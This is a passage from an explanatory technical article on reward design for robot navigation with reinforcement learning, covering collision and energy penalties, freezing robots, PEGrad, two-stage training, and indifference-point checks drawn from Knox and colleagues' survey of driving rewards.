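| *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach* (2025) | +1 | −0.25 | within 0.2 m of a person |
| Xiong and colleagues (2025) | +500 | −100 minor, −500 crash | none |
| *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation* (2026) | +1 | −0.5 person, −0.05 object | within 0.2 m of a person |
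| Soualhi and colleagues (2026) | +10 | −10 | when personal-space cost rises |
| Malmir and colleagues (2026) | +50 | −50 | within 2 m of a person (centre to centre), or under 2.5 s to collision |

The size of a penalty relative to the other reward terms determines how much collision risk is worth taking. Its size alone means little, because multiplying every term by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged.

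Collisions remain common in recent results. Malmir and colleagues tested their policy in 30,000 simulated runs in a room 10 m square. The robot collided with a pedestrian in 4.5% of runs with five people in the room and in 17.4% with ten. It ran out of time in fewer than 0.5% of runs at every crowd size. *OASIS* (2026), which combines learning with safety constraints, reports a 77.4% success rate and a 19.2% collision rate over five simulated scenarios, counting departures from the permitted area as collisions. In Liang and colleagues' maze tests, the robot had to reach a series of five goals. Collisions ended 9% of these series when the path to each goal was up to 15 m long, and 13% when it was up to 20 m.

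These percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the robots, crowds and distances differ. Malmir and colleagues also cite evidence that the way simulated people move during training markedly changes the resulting policy.

### When the penalty is too weak

If collisions carry little penalty, a robot can use them to save time. In *Sight Over Site*, Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) tested DD-PPO, a well-known navigation policy trained in a simulator that lets robots collide with walls and slide along them. The task was to get a target into view. The policy succeeded in 94% of runs under its training conditions, 74% without sliding, and 20% when any collision ended the run.

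Kuhlmann and colleagues trained their own policy with a penalty of 10 for a collision, and a collision also ended the run. Its success rate fell only from 92% to 81% over the same three tests. The penalty does not explain the whole difference from DD-PPO, because they trained their policy specifically for this task. But DD-PPO's own results show that it relied heavily on contact.

Even a small collision penalty can help. *The One RING* (2024) describes an indoor navigation policy that was at first trained without one. Collisions wasted time and each step reduced the reward, so the reward already discouraged them somewhat. Adding a penalty of 0.1 cut the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03% and raised the share of runs without collisions from 47% to 61%.

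### When the penalty is too strong

Robots have long tended to stop in crowds. A planner that does not account for people making room may classify every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stands still. Researchers call this the freezing robot problem. *HiCrowd* (2026) measures it as the share of time steps in which the robot's speed is zero. Other papers count timeouts, though a bad route can also cause a timeout.

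A large collision penalty can teach a robot to freeze. In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022) trained simulated pedestrians with different penalties for each time step in contact. When 12 pedestrians crossed a circle, they reliably reached their goals with a penalty of about 0.05 and navigated worse with higher or lower penalties.

They then tried penalties of up to 20 at a crossing with 50 pedestrians. Their standard reward for reaching the goal is 10, so a single step of contact at the highest penalty would cancel the reward for two arrivals. At that setting, most pedestrians stood still and the success rate fell. Energy use was the lowest of all the settings tested, so a designer judging by energy alone would have chosen this setting despite its lower success rate. With some other design choices, one group walked to its destination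 while the other stood still, giving a success rate of 50%.

Near-miss penalties can also make a robot too cautious. *EmoBipedNav* (2025) describes a two-legged robot that normally loses 0.1 of reward for entering someone's discomfort zone. Raising this penalty to 0.6 reduced intrusions but slowed trips. The final values came from trial and error.

Designers often respond by penalizing hesitation as well. Xiong and colleagues reward their robot at every step for speed and turning, to discourage freezing. Kuhlmann and colleagues subtract 0.5 when the robot stays in a small area for more than three steps, because it had learned to rotate in place and collect a reward for facing the target. Malmir and colleagues apply a penalty of 50 for a timeout, the same as for a collision.

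Giving timeouts and collisions the same penalty helps explain why their robot almost never timed out but often hit people. If a crowd blocks the way and time is running out, waiting leads to a penalty of 50. Pushing forward risks the same penalty for a collision but offers some chance of earning 50 for arrival. Malmir and colleagues acknowledge that this choice makes the robot less safe. The training algorithm softens the effect, because at a timeout it also counts the reward the robot could still have expected. The equal penalties also don't match a delivery company's interests, since injuring a pedestrian is worse than delivering a meal late.

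### The racetrack study

Sivashangaran, Khairnar and Eskandarian (2025), in *Mobile Robot Exploration Without Maps via Out-of-Distribution Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that removing collision penalties could improve a robot's driving. They trained a small car-like robot on a simulated racetrack, hoping it would learn skills for exploring unfamiliar places. At first, they rewarded throttle and penalized collisions and driving near the walls. The robot stayed too far from the walls, which slowed its laps, and it explored less.

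A simpler reward worked better. It was the square of the throttle setting, with no collision penalty, and touching a wall ended the run. Sivashangaran and colleagues call this a sparse reward, although the robot receives it at every step. A crash still meant losing all future reward. At full throttle the robot received 1 per step, which over an endless run gives a discounted total of 100 with their discount factor of 0.99. This strongly discouraged hitting the walls but didn't encourage keeping a wide margin, and the robot learned to cut close to the inside of each corner, as racing drivers do.

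The policy then failed on the real robot, which zigzagged. In simulation, the policy had learned to go faster by swinging the steering rapidly from side to side, which exploited flaws in the physics engine. The real sensors and motors could not keep up with such rapid changes. Sivashangaran and colleagues changed the reward to five times the squared throttle, or 5 at full throttle, but gave −2 instead whenever the steering went from full lock on one side to full lock on the other in one step. As written, this rule would not catch a swing that stopped just short of full lock, but it was enough to make the policy work on the real robot.

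The retrained robot drove through a cluttered laboratory and a forest, and avoided pedestrians at 1 m/s. In a simulated area of trees and boulders, it covered 88% of the ground. Policies trained in that area with the older, shaped reward covered 52% and 8%, despite three times as much training. The training environment also differed, so this comparison cannot show how much the simpler reward contributed.

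The study is good evidence that wall penalties can make a robot too timid, but it does not show that a delivery robot can do without near-miss penalties. Passing close to a wall on a racetrack saves time and bothers nobody, but someone may be standing on the inside of a sidewalk corner.

### What a collision count leaves out

Most of these studies report the percentage of runs that include a collision, which depends on how long each run is. In Malmir and colleagues' room with five people, 4.5% of runs ended with the robot hitting a pedestrian. If a 500 m delivery consisted of 50 such runs, each with the same independent risk, the chance of at least one collision would be about 90%. Most sidewalks are much emptier than that room, but a low rate per run may still be too high for a delivery service.

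Counting collisions also gives a gentle touch the same weight as a hard impact. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) therefore records the robot's speed at first contact and how many time steps the contact lasts, and groups obstacles by how serious a collision would be. People and animals are in the highest group because a collision can injure them and they may move unpredictably, while sturdy objects that would suffer little damage are in the lowest. Some rewards make a similar distinction, such as the one in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation*, which penalizes hitting a person ten times as heavily as hitting an object. An operator's costs also depend on what the robot hits and how hard.

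A count of collisions or near misses also doesn't usually show who was at fault. Malmir and colleagues' penalty applies whenever the robot and a person come within 0.65 m of each other, centre to centre. The penalty is the same whether the robot runs into a person or a person walks into the stationary robot. The robot cannot back away from an approaching person, because its sensors face forward and the researchers do not allow it to reverse.

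A pushy robot could also achieve a low collision count in simulation if the simulated pedestrians get out of its way. In one of the *HiCrowd* tests, the pedestrians avoid the robot using ORCA, a method in which each party makes half the adjustment needed to avoid a collision. Malmir and colleagues note that real pedestrians do not reliably do this.

A robot on a street can cause harm without touching anyone. Someone may step into the road to avoid it, a cyclist may fall while braking for it, or it may freeze across a narrow sidewalk and block a wheelchair user. Measures of closeness capture some of these cases. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach* counts every approach within 0.5 m of a person as discomfort. *EmoBipedNav* varies the distance with the person's apparent mood, from 0.2 m for someone happy to 0.5 m for someone in a negative mood. Soualhi and colleagues measure social behavior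 only in runs where the robot reaches its goal, because failed runs are often short and would distort the averages. Their social measures therefore exclude any intrusion during a run that ended in a collision or a timeout.

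## Penalties for energy use

Designers penalize energy use because a robot that wastes its battery makes fewer trips per charge. But an energy penalty also directly encourages the robot to stand still. In a crowd simulated by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, pedestrians used the least energy when the collision penalty was so high that most of them stood still. Most energy penalties in use measure something other than the energy the battery supplies, and a robot can often reduce them by driving slowly or not at all.

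### Where the battery's energy goes

The battery powers the computer and sensors all the time, and the motors when the robot moves. At a steady speed on level ground:

battery power = fixed load + (resistance × speed) ÷ motor efficiency

When the robot brakes, some motors can act as generators and return part of the energy:

battery power = fixed load − recovery efficiency × braking power

For example, a delivery robot might have a fixed load of 60 W from its computer and sensors and a rolling resistance of 20 N. If motor losses are ignored, driving one metre at 0.5 m/s takes two seconds and uses 140 J, of which the computer and sensors use 120 J and the wheels use 20 J. At 1.5 m/s, the same metre takes two thirds of a second and uses 60 J, of which the wheels still use 20 J. An energy term that counts only the mechanical work of the wheels therefore misses the whole difference between the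 two speeds. Air resistance adds less than 1 N for a robot of this size at 1.5 m/s, so it hardly changes the result. The reasons for a delivery robot to drive slowly are safety and comfort rather than saving energy.

Measurements suggest that real robots draw substantial power whether or not they are moving. *Modeling the power consumption of a Wifibot* (2015) reports an idle power of about 23 W for a small wheeled robot. Liu, Shi and Shin (2025), in *Power-Efficient Autonomous Mobile Robots*, measured a robot that drew between 30 and 90 W. When it navigated autonomously, its motors used 16.6% of the power and its graphics processor used more than 37%. The computer also kept running at high power while the robot stood still, because it checked for obstacles at the same rate.

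Their measurements show how easily a designer can reduce the energy used for turning but increase the total. Slowing the robot's turns from 1.2 to 0.4 radians per second cut the power for turning from 92.1 W to 19.4 W, and the energy from about 77 J to 49 J per radian. But the slower turn takes three times as long. With the illustrative robot's fixed load of 60 W included, the total would rise from about 127 J to 199 J per radian.

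Liu, Shi and Shin also built a system that adjusts the motors and the computer together. For example, it can run obstacle detection less often when the view is barely changing and no collision is near. The system cut power by 38.1% while tasks took less than 6% longer, so the energy per task fell by about a third. A navigation policy that controls only speed and turning cannot make most of these savings, because it can reduce the computer's energy use only by finishing the trip sooner.

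### What the usual energy terms measure

Reward functions rarely include a term for battery power. The table compares some common substitutes, assuming the illustrative robot drives steadily on level ground and has wheels with a radius of 0.1 m.

| Measure | One metre at 0.5 m/s | One metre at 1.5 m/s | One minute parked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery energy | 140 J | 60 J | 3,600 J |
| Mechanical work | 20 J | 20 J | 0 |
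| Wheel torque, added up over time | 4 N·m·s | 1.3 N·m·s | 0 |
| Size of the action, if the action is a speed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Size of the action, if the action is an acceleration | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Torque, the turning force of a motor, happens to rank the two speeds correctly here because the wheels need the same torque at either speed and the slow robot applies it for longer. None of the four substitutes penalizes parking.

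Penalizing the size of the action is the simplest option, since the software already has that number. But commands of the same size can use very different amounts of energy. Li and colleagues trained a wheeled robot with propellers to climb steps, and a propeller command on this robot uses far more electricity than a wheel command of the same size. They therefore measured how much power the propellers and wheels draw and used those figures in the reward. This estimate leaves out the motors that tilt the propellers. It also depends on the commanded speed, so it misses the extra current a wheel draws when it stalls against a step.

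Tonti, Rabault and Vinuesa (2024), in *Navigation in a Simplified Urban Flow Through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simulated drone a penalty proportional to its speed relative to the air. This favors flying with the wind. In still air, though, doubling the speed doubles the penalty per step and halves the number of steps, so the total energy penalty for a straight trip is the same at any speed. A drone holding its position in still air receives no energy penalty, although real drones use a lot of power to hover. Tonti and colleagues also subtracted a fixed amount from the reward at every step, which separately favors faster trips.

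Torque penalties track a motor's electricity use more closely. The current in a motor is roughly proportional to its torque, and the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. A leg or an arm can therefore use a lot of power while holding still, even though it does no mechanical work. *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deniz, Parsons and Auat Cheein, 2026) uses a formula fitted to the measured power of a humanoid robot's arm. By this formula, an elbow motor holding a steady 5 N·m draws about 10 W more than one applying no torque.

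Deniz and colleagues use the full formula only to evaluate the finished policy. The reward instead uses the sum of the squared torques, which takes less computation and changes smoothly. Squared torque captures heat in the windings, which is most of the loss in the shoulder and elbow, but not friction, which is most of the loss in the wrist. The joint that swings the hand from side to side loses about 11 W to friction at full speed, and none of that appears in the reward. The torque term also has a weight of only 0.00005. If the squared torques add up to 100, the penalty is 0.005 per step, or 1.5 over the longest possible run, compared with a bonus of 700 for reaching the target. A penalty this small will not make the arm stay still, but it may not save much energy either.

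### Braking and looking ahead

The sign of an energy term can also be wrong. Sabaa and Emam (2026), in *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following*, trained a policy to drive a simulated 1,500 kg electric car along a 52 m S-shaped road and stop at the end. The car could recover 65% of its braking energy. They compared two energy terms:

- simple term = size of the acceleration or braking ÷ its maximum
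- signed term = (driving power − 0.65 × braking power) ÷ a constant

The simple term penalizes braking as much as accelerating, even though only braking recovers energy. The signed term becomes negative during braking, which adds to the reward.

Sabaa and Emam also tested whether giving the policy information about the road ahead helped. The basic policy received only the road curvature and target speed at its current position. The other version also received these values at 5, 15 and 30 m ahead, so it could prepare for the stop. For comparison, they ran model predictive control, which uses a model of the car to plan the next five seconds, carries out the first step of the plan and then plans again.

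| Controller | Energy recovered, as a share of energy used for driving | Typical distance from the path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy with the simple term | 9.3% | 0.46 m |
| Same, with a view of the road ahead | 23.1% | 0.31 m |
| Policy with the signed term | 32.7% | 0.40 m |
| Same, with a view of the road ahead | 47.9% | 0.31 m |
| Model predictive control | 59.9% | 0.47 m |

Each result for a learned policy comes from a single random seed and a single starting position, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The two energy terms differ in weight as well as sign. The simple term duplicated a penalty already in the reward, which raised the total weight on acceleration and braking to 0.45, compared with 0.15 for the signed term. Some of the improvement may come from the signed term's lighter penalty on braking. Sabaa and Emam also multiply driving power by the motor's efficiency, whereas a physical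 model would divide by it. Correcting this would scale all the percentages by the same factor without changing their order.

A car can have a high recovery rate and still use a lot of energy, because speeding up more than necessary gives it more energy to recover. A simple steering controller in the same study recovered slightly more energy than model predictive control, 25.2 kJ compared with 25.0 kJ, but it used so much more to drive that its net consumption was almost twice as high. The best learned policy closed 76% of the gap in recovery rate but used 54% more net energy than model predictive control. Over 30 starting positions, it used 87% more.

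Model predictive control saved energy without an energy term in its objective, which covers only the distance from the path, the heading, the speed and the size of the control inputs. It saved energy because it could plan a smooth stop. For a delivery robot, too, planning far enough ahead to avoid needless acceleration may help more than a carefully designed penalty.

Recovered energy matters much less for a sidewalk robot. The car in this study has 48,000 J of kinetic energy at its top speed of 8 m/s, while a 50 kg delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s has about 56 J. Even if the robot recovered 65% of that at every stop, it would gain about 37 J each time, less than the illustrative robot uses to drive one metre. It could recover more going downhill, but only on slopes steeper than about 4%, where gravity outweighs rolling resistance.

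### Why the robot may learn to stay parked

An untrained robot almost never reaches the customer, but every movement incurs an energy penalty. Training therefore makes movement less likely, and a robot that has stopped moving cannot discover the bonus for arriving. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) describes staying still to save energy as a local optimum, meaning a policy that scores better than any slightly different one but worse than some very different policy.

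If the weight on energy is too high, the best policy can even be to stay parked. Suppose the reward is RUMOR's arrival bonus of 15 minus a weight times the mechanical work of the wheels, which is 20 J per metre for the illustrative robot. Ignoring discounting, a 6 m trip is worth making only if the weight is below 0.125 per joule. The limit falls to 0.0375 for a 20 m trip and 0.0015 for a 500 m delivery. A weight that suits the short trips in a training simulator could therefore make a longer delivery not worth attempting.

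Counting the fixed load changes this comparison, because a parked robot then incurs a penalty too. In a run with a time limit of 100 seconds, the illustrative robot uses 6,000 J if it stays parked, but only 1,200 J if it drives 20 m at 1.5 m/s and ends the run by arriving. The fixed load adds the same penalty to every step whatever the robot does, so it works like the constant penalty of 0.01 per step that Wang and colleagues use. However, it does not help an untrained robot, which still uses more energy moving at random than standing still. It also gives the robot a reason to crash, since a crash ends the run and stops the penalties. A robot that crashes after 10 m has used only 600 J, so the collision penalty and the lost arrival bonus must outweigh the reduction in its energy penalty.

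A weight for an energy penalty can work well for one task and badly for another. In *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated dog to run with different weights on a penalty for the sum of its absolute motor torques. The dog ran about as well with a weight of 0.01 as with no penalty, but it crawled when the weight was 0.1. That higher weight worked well when the dog only had to walk and when a humanoid had to sit down.

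Li and colleagues started with one policy that had learned to climb without an energy penalty, then continued training it with five different penalty weights. The figures are for simulated steps 6 cm high, and the energy figures include only runs in which the robot climbed exactly one step.

| Weight on energy | Runs in which the robot climbed at least one step | Energy used when it climbed one step |
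| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 52.6% | 740 J |
| 4 | 39.8% | 658 J |
| 8 | 11.8% | 505 J |

The success rate was about the same at a weight of 6 as at 4, and then collapsed. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so the exact weight at which it drops is uncertain. It is important to compare energy over an equal number of steps climbed, because a robot that gives up early uses less energy in total. A delivery company has the same problem if it looks at energy per trip without checking how many trips succeeded. Electricity is also a small part of the company's costs. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the illustrative robot's energy for a 500 m delivery costs less than half a cent, even at the slower speed.

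### Saving energy only where it does not hurt the task

Peri and colleagues propose a method called PEGrad that needs no weight on energy. It treats the task as more important than energy and tries to save energy only in ways that leave task performance unchanged. At each update, it works as follows:

1. One critic estimates the future task reward, and a second critic estimates the future energy use.
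2. The software calculates two sets of small changes to the policy network. One would improve task performance and the other would reduce energy use.
3. It removes the part of the energy change that points along the task change, in either direction. What remains is at right angles to the task change.
4. If the remaining energy change is larger than the task change, the software scales it down to the same size.
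5. It adds the two changes and updates the policy.

If g is the task change and e is the energy change, step 3 is

e′ = e − [(g · e) ÷ (g · g)] × g

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the policy has only two adjustable numbers. The task change is (2, 0) and the energy change is (−3, 4). Simply adding them gives (−1, 4), which moves the first number in the wrong direction for the task. PEGrad removes the −3, leaving (0, 4), and scales this down to (0, 2). The final update is (2, 2), which keeps the whole task change and still saves energy.

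The reasoning behind step 3 is like walking along a hillside, where a short step at right angles to the uphill direction hardly changes your height. This is only approximately true, and less so for larger steps. The software also estimates both changes from a limited batch of experience. In the simulated tests, it then passed the result to Adam, a standard training method that rescales the change to each parameter separately, so the final step was no longer exactly at right angles to the task change. Evidence that the method preserves task performance therefore has to come from experiments.

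Peri and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated tasks with four-legged and humanoid robots, using three random seeds per task. Their measure of energy use, the sum of the absolute motor torques, fell by 64% on average compared with ordinary training, at comparable task performance. They chose this measure because mechanical power can greatly underestimate battery current when a motor pushes hard but barely moves. It leaves out the computer and sensors, so a real robot's total energy use would not necessarily fall by 64%.

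For comparison, Peri and colleagues adapted an earlier method that removes the conflicting part of the energy change only when it would hurt the task. Their adaptation did not limit the size of the energy change. On all four humanoid tasks, it earned almost no task reward, and the robot fell over with little use of its motors. Peri and colleagues suspect that the missing limit was the reason.

A real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, drew about 20% less current walking on a rubber mat when trained with PEGrad than when trained with a carefully tuned torque penalty, and about 13% less than with the manufacturer's controller. When it stood still, PEGrad and the tuned penalty gave similar results. Compared with the tuned penalty, PEGrad reduced current by about 25% on concrete and 8% on grass, each averaged over two trials. Outdoors, however, the robot sometimes walked more slowly than commanded.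 The figures are for current at each moment, not per metre, so slower walking could account for some of the reduction. On concrete, walking 25% slower would cancel the whole advantage per metre.

The method still needed careful reward design. In one early attempt, no rule limited the height of the robot's body, so the policy raised it as high as possible to reduce torque and took short, rapid steps. Another policy, trained without any reward for walking style, moved two legs and dragged the other two. Peri and colleagues solved this by adding a separately weighted reward for moving like the manufacturer's controller. PEGrad protects only the terms that the designer includes in the task reward. For a delivery robot, these would need to include collision penalties and some penalty for time. Otherwise the robot could save torque by passing closer to people or arriving late.

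### Learning the task first

Freitag and colleagues take a different approach: the robot first learns the task without penalties for how it moves, and the penalties come later. They divide the reward into task terms, such as progress toward the goal, and behavior terms, such as smooth or efficient movement. The combined reward is

reward = (1 − w) × task terms + w × behavior terms

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Training has two stages:

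1. The robot trains with w = 0. The software stores the task reward and the behavior reward of every step separately.
2. The software watches the average task reward. Once this has stopped rising and is at least 1.5 times what a random policy earns, the second stage begins.
3. Over the next 200,000 steps, w rises gradually from 0 to its final value.
4. The software recalculates the reward of every stored step with the current w, so the robot can keep learning from its earlier experience.

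The last step requires a training method that reuses old experience, so it works with SAC but not with PPO. The timing of the switch made little difference in the tests, as long as the first stage was long enough for the robot to learn the task.

Freitag and colleagues tested the method on a simulated mobile robot that had to reach a goal among fixed and moving obstacles. The success rate was 52.4% when the robot was trained with the full reward from the start and 65.8% when it was trained in two stages, averaged over three final weights with three random seeds each. In a set of robot-arm tasks, two-stage training raised the success rate from 62.1% to 97.6% at a final weight of 0.25.

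The behavior terms in the mobile robot's reward favor a speed close to 1.2 m/s, low acceleration and staying near a planned path. The reward does not include measured energy, so the result is only indirect evidence about energy penalties, though it is good evidence that delaying the behavior terms helps a robot learn to navigate. Freitag and colleagues also left out a collision penalty because they found that it mainly hindered exploration.

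The reward designed by Freitag and colleagues may still encourage the robot to put off arriving. They let each behavior term be positive so that the robot would not learn to crash immediately to escape penalties. With a final weight of 0.5, a robot that circles at the preferred speed earns about 0.5 per step, leaving aside the term for staying near the path. Twenty more steps of circling therefore earn as much as the bonus of 10 for reaching the goal, which ends the run. One policy trained on the full reward from the start took slightly longer runs and earned a slightly higher average reward than its two-stage counterpart, but did not reach the goal more often. They kept the goal bonus at full strength throughout training because, in a test where it shrank during the second stage, ignoring the goal became the better strategy.

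A two-stage schedule helps the robot find the goal, but it does not change the final reward. If the final penalty weight makes standing still the best policy, a robot that has learned to drive can learn to stop. In the robot-arm tasks, success fell to almost zero at a final weight of 0.75, with or without the first stage. Li and colleagues' climbing robot learned its task before the energy penalty began, and a weight of 8 still ruined its performance.

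Other evidence for adding the penalty late is mixed. Sabaa and Emam trained their car in five phases and added the signed energy term in the last one. In a shorter comparison, the policy trained this way used a net 26.9 kJ, compared with 63.7 kJ for a policy trained in a single phase. They credit the late introduction of the energy term. But according to their list of weights, the single-phase policy never had an energy term, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the timing from that of the term itself. Freitag and colleagues also cite a study of self-driving trucks by Pathare and colleagues, which added reward terms in three stages and found this largely ineffective.

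## How the weights set a price on each collision

When a designer adds up reward terms for collisions, energy and progress, the weights determine how much of one the robot should give up for another. In RUMOR, a collision subtracts 15 from the reward and a metre of progress adds 2.5, so one collision cancels 6 m of progress. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues modelled RUMOR's reward on two earlier ones and wanted a robot that arrives quickly without collisions, but this ratio follows from their weights whether or not they intended it.

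### Exchange rates in published rewards

An energy penalty would also set an exchange rate between collisions and energy. Suppose a designer subtracts 0.001 from RUMOR's reward for every joule of work the wheels do, a weight low enough to keep a 500 m delivery worth attempting. A collision then reduces the reward as much as 15,000 J of wheel work. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs less than a tenth of a cent.

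A collision also ends the run, so the robot loses the reward it would have earned on top of the collision penalty. For a robot 1 m from the customer, that is another 17.5.

Knox and colleagues collected driving rewards in which these rates differ enormously. LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, loses 1 point per second and about 2,330 points for a collision at its average speed, so a collision carries the same penalty as 39 minutes of driving. The reward published with the CARLA driving simulator in 2017 gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage. A car that is wrecked therefore loses the reward for 0.02 mm of progress, plus any penalty for leaving its lane.

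*From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025) trained a navigation model with rewards of +2,000 for arrival, −200 for a collision and −10 for leaving the walkable area. Each of these events ends the run. If a robot can avoid hitting someone only by driving off the sidewalk, it receives one-twentieth of the collision penalty for doing so, regardless of what is in the road.

A weighted sum also keeps each rate constant, which doesn't always match what people want. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Both earn the same average reward for progress, but passengers would much prefer the second. Food delivery customers would too, since half a route is worth nothing to them.

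### The indifference point

A designer can check these rates by turning them into a probability. A robot can always stay parked, with a known return. Setting out is a gamble between a success and a crash. The indifference point is the success probability p at which both choices have the same expected return:

p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked)

Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] ÷ [G(success) − G(crash)]

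If we ignore discounting and the small proximity penalty, a successful trip on a hypothetical 10 m route earns 40 under RUMOR's reward (25 for progress plus 15 for arrival). A crash halfway earns −2.5 (12.5 for progress minus 15 for the collision), and staying parked earns 0. Setting out and staying parked have equal expected reward when about 6% of trips succeed (2.5 ÷ 42.5), so the reward favours setting out even if the robot crashes on 15 trips for every one it completes.

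The progress term causes most of this, because the robot keeps the progress reward it earned before a crash. With only the arrival and collision terms, the indifference point would be 50%, and it would stay there if the designer added progress as a potential that is zero whenever an episode ends. On routes longer than 12 m, RUMOR's reward favours setting out at any success probability. Discounting lowers the indifference point further. At full speed on the 10 m route, a halfway crash has a discounted return of almost zero, so the indifference point is also almost zero.

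Solving the formula for the collision penalty gives 12.5 + 40 × p ÷ (1 − p) for the 10 m route, where p is the chosen indifference point.

| Lowest success rate at which the robot should set out | Collision penalty needed |
| --- | --- |
| 6% | 15 |
| 50% | 52.5 |
| 90% | 372.5 |
| 99% | 3,972.5 |
| 99.9% | 39,972.5 |

An operator who wants the robot to attempt only trips with at least a 99% chance of success would need a penalty about 265 times RUMOR's. Other recent rewards are similarly lenient about collisions. *From Seeing to Experiencing* has an indifference point of 9%, counting only arrival and collision. The indifference point is zero in the reward by Malmir and colleagues, which penalizes a timeout as heavily as a collision.

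### The survey of learned driving

Knox and colleagues applied this test in a survey of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined 10 of the papers closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details.

In the 13 papers that clearly used shaping, the rewards encouraged cars to stay near the lane centre, pass other vehicles, avoid changing lanes or steer straight at all times. Such rewards can be harmful, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. None of the eight that were examined closely described its shaping reward separately from its true reward. Only one discussed the harm shaping had done, which was that its racing car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line.

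The next test compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well and then crashes halfway. It covered nine of the 10 rewards, because the other came from a task in which collisions were impossible. Seven of the nine failed by giving the crashing car a higher return. The table gives the returns for both rewards that passed and three that failed.

| Task | Successful trip | Crash halfway | Parked |
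| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossing an intersection | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 |
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | −31 | about −2,340 | −120 |
| City driving (CARLA) | 1,003 | 501 | 0 |
| Driving through a roundabout | 1,225 | 601.5 | −50 |
| Highway driving | 1,358 | 674 | 0 |

(For the LeTS-Drive crash, Knox and colleagues print −516, but the reward formula and their own indifference point both give about −2,340.)

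The three failing reward functions give points for speed or distance throughout the route. Half a trip earns hundreds of points, while the collision penalty is 10 or less.

The two rewards that passed have indifference points of 83% for the intersection and 96% for LeTS-Drive. These sound demanding, but the routes are only about 20 m and 40 m long. Knox and colleagues converted them into distances:

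km per collision = [p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5] × route length in km

The first part counts the successful trips for each crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip that ends in the crash. The results are 0.11 km per collision for the intersection and 1.02 km for LeTS-Drive. Knox and colleagues estimated how often a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes by multiplying the usual rate for that age by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would score better than not driving for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as this driver.

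These figures are rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume some route lengths and speeds, the human figures include only collisions reported to the police, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. Such errors are small compared with a factor of 2,000. A low indifference point means that the reward gives a car that drives badly no reason to stay parked. It doesn't mean that a trained car will crash that often, because all nine rewards still score a successful trip highest.

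### Eight checks, applied to a delivery robot

The survey used eight checks that a designer can run on any reward. A reward that fails any of the first four has a flaw, and failing any of the last four is a warning.

1. Does the reward include shaping that could change the best policy? A bonus for keeping to the middle of the sidewalk discourages a delivery robot from pulling over for a wheelchair. Knox and colleagues advise writing the true reward and the shaping reward separately, and reporting the return from each.
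2. Does the reward rank outcomes as people would? Nearly everyone would rather leave the robot at the depot than have it hit a cyclist halfway to the customer. RUMOR's reward fails this check on any route longer than 12 m.
3. Does the indifference point match the risk that people would accept? If the city and the operator want at least 99% of trips to end without a collision, an indifference point of 6% is far too low.
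4. Can the robot learn a loophole? If a robot keeps circling a block, the designer can calculate the return of that run with and without the extra laps. A higher return with the laps reveals a loophole.
5. Is an outcome missing? If no term covers blocked curb ramps, the robot has no reason to avoid stopping on one.
6. Do two terms count the same outcome? A collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs both charge for the robot's broken wheel, but only the first covers a pedestrian's bruised leg. Separate terms for injuries, damage to other people's property and repairs would remove the overlap.
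7. Did the designer tune the reward by trial and error? A team might double the progress weight because its robot dawdles in the simulator. That also halves the price of a collision, measured in metres of progress, on every street where the robot will work.
8. Is the description of the task complete? A parked robot's return can depend on the time limit, so nobody can calculate the indifference point without it. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues give the time limit, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run. Only 1 of the 10 driving papers did so.

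For the seventh check, eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases: for tuning a separate shaping reward, and when watching the robot changes the designer's view of what the task should be. They suspect that designers guess at weights partly because the terms have different units. This is one reason Knox and colleagues propose stating the whole reward in money.

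### Would a realistic penalty stop the robot from learning?

A collision penalty of several thousand could keep the robot from ever leaving the depot. Early in training it crashes often, so it gets a higher reward by staying parked, but then it gets no practice.

The penalties in the table above show how strong this effect is. Suppose a half-trained robot completes 60% of its 10 m trips and crashes halfway on the rest. Its average return is +8 with a penalty of 52.5, which gives it a reason to keep driving, but −1,560 with a penalty of 3,972.5.

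Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty for learning depends on how well the robot currently drives, but the true reward should not, because it describes the task. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the robot improves. The low penalty is then temporary shaping, and the robot ends up training on the true reward.

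They did not test this. The closest evidence concerns other penalties. Freitag and colleagues, whose two-stage training added behavior terms late, cite a 2022 study of robotic assembly by Leyendecker and colleagues. In that study, training on the full reward tended to get stuck in poor policies, but raising the penalty weights as the robot's success improved produced a working one. Assembly is very different from driving among pedestrians, so the result may not carry over. A gradual increase also wouldn't help a robot that never becomes safe enough. If the robot still crashes on 5% of its trips when the indifference point reaches 99%, it should learn to stay parked, which is what an operator who chose that threshold deliberately should want.

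### What happens when experts tune by trial and error

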